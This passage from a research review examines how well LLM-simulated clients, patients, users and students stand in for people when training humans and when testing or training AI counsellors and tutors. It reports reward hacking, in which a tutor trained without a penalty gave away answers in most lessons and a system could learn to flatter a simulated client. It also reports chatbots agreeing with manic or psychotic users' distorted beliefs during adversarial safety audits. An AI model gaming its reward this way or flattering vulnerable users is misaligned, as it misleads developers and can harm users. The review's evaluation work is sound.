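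Seventeen of the 25 wished the client could say how they had made it feel. Louie and colleagues thought something similar was missing from the text version, where clients gave no sign of noticing empathy.

### Whether the skill carries over to people

Of the three questions, the evidence is strongest on whether the clients seem real. Most people find them convincing in a short text chat, but less so when the clients speak or when users can compare them with something better. Rudolph and colleagues found some evidence that trainees behave differently with a model than with a classmate. Neither of the CARE trials tested whether practice makes counsellors better with real people. The most relevant evidence on that comes from medicine.

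*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 51 clinicians and students talked to human actors playing cancer patients before and after 30 minutes of training. Half practised on a virtual patient and received automated feedback, while the rest read about the same skills. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the virtual patient's replies within limits set by a script. The actors scored each conversation, as did four raters who watched recordings without knowing which training the participant had received or whether the conversation came before or after it.

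On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.52 to 0.67 after practice and from 0.59 to 0.65 after reading. Practice improved scores by 0.09 more than reading did (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14). This is evidence that practising on a model can change how people talk to a human being, but it is weaker than it looks. The two groups ended up almost level, and the practice group may have improved more partly because it started lower. Haut and colleagues tested everyone on the same day, and they compared practice plus feedback with reading, so practice with another person might have worked just as well.

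Participants rated the virtual patient's realism at only 3.4 out of 5, and some called it "creepy", but they rated the feedback at 4.7. Along with the CARE results, this suggests that trainees can learn from an unconvincing client if the feedback is good, and that a convincing client doesn't guarantee learning.

A longer trial, *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training* (Wang, Duggal and colleagues, 2026), found no significant benefit from access to a simulated patient. It randomly assigned 50 British medical students to their usual course or to the same course with three months of access to a patient played by GPT-4o mini. Examiners scored the students' communication in two practical exams a year apart, the second after the practice period. Both groups improved, and the students with the simulator improved somewhat more. With groups of only 22 and 28 students,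 the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Wang and colleagues cite earlier trials with conflicting results. In one trial of 56 students, those who practised on a GPT patient scored 87 in a practical exam, compared with 74 for those who practised through role-play. *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) found that practice with human actors did better than practice with an AI patient among 378 students. However, that result is based on students' ratings of their own skills, and the CARE study shows that such ratings can be misleading.

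Medical consultations also differ from counselling because a doctor explaining a prognosis can follow known steps, while a counsellor depends more on how the client responds from one message to the next. Simulated clients seem weakest at these responses. A useful counselling trial would assign trainees to practise on either simulated clients or classmates, and both groups would get the same feedback. Several weeks later, each trainee would counsel an actor or, under supervision, a real client, and raters who didn't know how the trainee had practised would score the session.

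## Simulated clients and students as testers and trainers of AI systems

Developers also use simulated clients and students to test and train AI counsellors and tutors. The simulated person talks to the AI system, a program or another model scores the conversation, and the developer uses the scores to compare systems or to train one. Training rewards high-scoring conversations, which makes the system more likely to behave the same way again.

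Suppose two AI counsellors talk to Dana, the nursing student who failed her exam. The first asks her who would be hardest to tell. The second writes that everyone fails sometimes and that she should stay positive. On a scale from 0 to 10, real clients' distress might fall by 3 points with the first counsellor and 1 point with the second. But if the simulated Dana thanks the counsellor and decides to phone home no matter what it writes, her distress might fall by 4 points with both. The simulated scores would then show no difference between the counsellors and overstate how much each one helps.

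Such a client is no use for training either. In a common training method, the system holds several conversations from the same starting point, and what it did in those that scored above average is reinforced. If Dana always improves by 4 points, no conversation scores above average, so the system learns nothing. If she improves slightly more when flattered, the system learns to flatter her. Few simulated clients are this extreme, but many improve faster than people do and respond only weakly to what the counsellor writes.

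### Clients who fill in questionnaires

*Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes ClientCAST, an early test in which simulated clients talked to AI therapists and then filled in five questionnaires about the session's outcome, the working alliance and their own feelings. The clients ran on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all long superseded.

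Each simulated client was based on one of 300 transcripts of counselling videos, 213 of good sessions and 87 of poor ones. A model extracted the human client's problem, symptoms and personality traits from the transcript. The model playing the client received this profile, the transcript, and instructions to talk to a different therapist in the same style.

To check whether the clients kept to their profiles, the researchers extracted a second profile from each new conversation and compared it with the first. The clients reproduced their problems and symptoms fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.90 for symptoms. They reproduced personality traits less consistently (0.57 to 0.78), and resistance to the therapist was among the least consistent. This is a problem when testing therapists, because a client who stops resisting is easier to help.

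The researchers also had the simulated clients fill in the questionnaires about the original human sessions. Scores for outcome and alliance differed clearly between good and poor sessions, especially with Claude 3 and Llama 3. Scores for positive feelings and arousal did not, which Wang and colleagues consider reasonable because a useful session can be uncomfortable.

However, the transcripts already contained the human clients' reactions. If a client became annoyed with a counsellor who lectured, the model only had to detect the annoyance. In a live test, the simulated client has to produce that reaction itself, and the study doesn't show that it would. The result is therefore better evidence that these models can rate transcripts than that they can stand in for clients.

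When the simulated clients talked to AI therapists, those with profiles from poor human sessions gave about the same scores as those with profiles from good ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the source of the profile doesn't affect the assessment, but the same result would appear if the clients got on with almost any therapist.

### Vulnerable users in safety tests

Safety tests often use simulated users who try to make the chatbot fail. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the resulting 30 users. Each user talked three times to each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.5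 then rated each conversation from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The chatbots behaved worst with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis, and their behaviour tended to worsen as conversations went on. Responses that are usually supportive could do harm, for example when a chatbot agreed with a user's distorted beliefs. Newer chatbots generally did better than older versions from the same company, except xAI's Grok.

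Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best (lowest) average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02. Because Claude models also played the users and did the rating, the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, and Claude's score rose to 1.9. They conclude that favouritism within the Claude family can't explain its lead. But they compared the 1.9 with GPT-5's original score, which might also have changed under the new user and judge, so the retest doesn't show which model is safer. Both companies have since released newer models.

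As a check, 27 clinicians rated 488 exchanges. Their ratings of the chatbots' behaviour correlated with the model's at 0.49, slightly higher than the correlation between two clinicians (0.41). They gave the conversations an average of 4.15 out of 5 for realism and called only 1% clearly artificial. The simulated users were therefore plausible, but the study had no conversations with real users for comparison. Weilnhammer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the simulated users against real patients.

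They describe the results as a "risk floor". That is fair if it means that these failures can happen, but the results don't set a minimum for how often they happen to ordinary users. Unlike most people who ask a chatbot for support, the model playing the user had instructions to choose messages likely to make the chatbot fail, and it could end the conversation once it succeeded.

In another experiment in the study, the researchers found the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation, rewrote the user message just before it to be calmer, and had the chatbot reply again. The new replies were much less concerning. A chatbot would therefore look more dangerous than it is if simulated users escalated more readily than real ones, and safer than it is if they escalated less readily.

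### Cooperative users and inflated scores

The best comparisons between simulated and human users come from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, GPT-5.2 handled airline and shop requests from people and from simulated users who had been given the same instructions. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People often left out details or lost patience, while simulated users tended to give their name, email address and order number at once. When GPT-4o played the user, about 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

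The error varies by task and by group of people. *Lost in Simulation* sorted 18 shop tasks into six equal groups by how often an AI agent completed them in five attempts with a simulated user, from 0% to 100%. With US participants, the agent completed 31% of the tasks in the 0% group and 39% in the 60% group. Simulation therefore made the hardest tasks look too hard and some moderate ones too easy.

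Chance probably explains part of the first gap. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks in the 0% group were not impossible.

Averaged over all six groups, the simulated success rate was 50% by design and the human rate was 45%, but the errors for individual groups were much larger than this difference. The average error across difficulty levels was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7). Subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated score would not correct for this.

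*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes two common remedies for over-cooperative simulated users: more detailed personas and training on real users' messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Flipping the Dialogue*, training a model called UserLM-8b on the human side of about 344,000 conversations with ChatGPT.

UserLM-8b was much better than GPT-4o at staying in the role of user. In one test, the user asked a quiz question, and the assistant claimed not to know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, avoided giving an answer in 39% of cases, compared with 94% for UserLM-8b. The assistant's measured performance also depended on which model played the user. On 65 mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o as the assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b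 did.

Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted those tasks, and UserLM-8b's faults could explain some of the drop. It conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added demands of its own. In the customer service study, it resembled people less than the best prompted models did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. GPT-5.2 also did worse with it than with people. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic, because the simulated user may be more difficult than a real one.

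### Whether training gains carry over to people

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* tested how simulated users affect an assistant's training. The researchers trained one copy of a small assistant with a role-playing model as the user, and another copy with a model fine-tuned on real users' messages as the user. Then 283 people chatted with two of the three versions side by side while writing a document such as a blog post, and chose the reply they preferred at each turn. The table also shows each version's score out of 100 with the two simulated users.

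| | Before training | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with the role-playing user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with the fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained version | | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing user raised its score with that user by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. Scores with the role-playing user also did not distinguish this assistant from one trained with the fine-tuned user, although people preferred the second assistant 57.3% of the time.

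The comparison is not exact, because the human participants did only writing tasks while the simulated conversations covered a wider range. It still shows that a gain found with simulated users can disappear with real ones. Giving the role-playing model personas helped somewhat, at least on a benchmark of real users' requests, but using a more capable model to play the user did not. Increasing the size of the model fine-tuned to act as the user, however, did improve the resulting assistants.

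### Training tutors on simulated students

In tutoring, a system can easily earn a high reward by giving away the answer. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, studied this by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to teach mathematics to a simulated student played by Llama 3.1 8B. After each lesson, the student tried the problem several times, and other models judged whether the tutor had been helpful without revealing the answer. The reward was:

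reward = s − λ(1 − a)

Here s is the share of the student's final answers that are correct, a is 1 if all the judges approve of the lesson and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the penalty for poor teaching. Suppose one tutor gives away the answer, so the student answers correctly 90% of the time but the judges object. Another tutor guides the student, who answers correctly 50% of the time, and the judges approve. With no penalty (λ = 0), the first tutor scores 0.9 and the second scores 0.5. With λ = 0.75, the first scores 0.15 and the second still scores 0.5.

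| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate (percentage points) | Lessons that gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash, a specialised tutor | 4.3 | 0.9% |

Without a penalty, training produced a tutor that gave away the answer in nine lessons out of ten. The penalty mostly fixed this while keeping more than half of the rise in the student's success rate. The student's success also depended on the teaching, since LearnLM raised its success rate by only 4.3 points.

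But the simulated student didn't learn as a child does. Llama's weights stayed the same throughout, and it took the final test on the same problem with the whole lesson in its prompt. The rise in its success rate therefore shows how useful the lesson was to Llama at that moment. A child might need much more explanation, or forget the lesson by the next day. In Do and colleagues' test, the same Llama model often corrected a wrong answer after being told only that the answer was wrong. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single student model and did not test the tutor with real students.

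### Students trained on individual records

*StudentSim* presents fine-tuned copies of individual learners, intended for training tutors. The learners include chess players, mathematics students and 15 learners of English. The researchers measured how closely the copies resembled the learners and how responsive they were, meaning how often the simulated student corrects a mistake after receiving guidance.

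The trained students were more responsive than GPT-5.4 in all three domains. In chess, they switched to the recommended move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. In mathematics, they reached the right answer 92% of the time, compared with 71%.

These scores compare the simulated students' revised answers with the correct ones, so they don't show whether the students respond as real learners would. The training examples also always ended in the correct answer. Real chess players surely don't find the best move nine times out of ten after a hint, so a lower score might be more realistic. This matters for training because a vague explanation earns almost the same reward as a clear one when the student nearly always understands.

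The researchers then used a simulated chess player to train a tutor. The tutor explained a mistake, the simulated player chose a new move, and a chess program measured the improvement. Competitive players judged 74 sets of explanations from this tutor and two others.

| | No reinforcement learning | Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | Trained with StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations with no misleading error | 75.7% | 71.6% | 90.5% |
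| Quality of guidance (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 3.08 | 3.31 |
| Personalisation (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 2.42 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained with StudentSim did best on all three measures, but its reward had two extra parts, one that penalised false statements about the board and one that favoured the intended teaching style. The largest gains were in accuracy and personalisation, which those parts rewarded directly. The smaller gain in guidance probably better reflects what the simulated student contributed, though the extra parts may have affected that too. A fair test would give the same extra rewards to the tutor trained with GPT-5.4. The judges only read the explanations, so their ratings don't show whether the tutor would improve anyone's chess.

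Adak and colleagues reviewed 88 studies of AI tutors and found that only 10 measured whether human students learned anything. Only one tested whether students later remembered what they had learned or could apply it to new material. Some of the other studies had different aims, such as estimating what a student knows, so the reviewers don't count them as failures.

The review also lists five ways in which a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is:

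- fake confusion
- competence leakage or leaked answers
- information leaking from the student's profile
- circularity, when the simulated student and the judge favour the same things
- learning that doesn't follow a human pattern

Adak and colleagues argue that researchers should check how a simulated student reacts to different kinds of teaching, as well as whether it sounds like a student.

### When an imperfect simulator is good enough

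Naous and colleagues argue that simulated users are an efficient way to find flaws that affect many people, while subtler questions still need experts or particular groups of users. This is a good argument for using simulated users to find serious faults. If a chatbot encourages a simulated user with mania to spend her savings, the transcript reveals a real problem as long as a person could plausibly have written her messages, even if she isn't a typical user. Finding no faults is weaker evidence of safety, because a cooperative simulated user may never put the chatbot in a difficult position.

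An imperfect simulator can also rank systems correctly if its errors affect them all equally, for example by adding 10 points to every score. The ranking fails when the simulator raises some systems' scores more than others', as the role-playing user did for the assistant trained with it. Developers should at least test a system with a different simulator from the one used to train it. In that study, testing with the fine-tuned user had already shown a 10-point gap between the two trained assistants.

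To check a simulator's ranking properly, researchers need to test the same systems with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order stays the same. The check should include several systems of similar quality, since almost any simulator can distinguish an excellent tutor from a terrible one. Including more systems also makes a matching order less likely to be due to chance. A simulator that ranked three systems at random would match the human order one time in six, compared with one in 120 for five systems.

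For tutors, the human comparison should include a later test that students take without help. For counselling systems, researchers should not assign people in crisis to a chatbot that might harm them, but they could recruit volunteers with milder problems, with a counsellor supervising, or look for the same failures in conversations that users have agreed to share. They would need to allow for differences between each chatbot's users, because a service that attracts more distressed users could have more failures even if it handles each one better.
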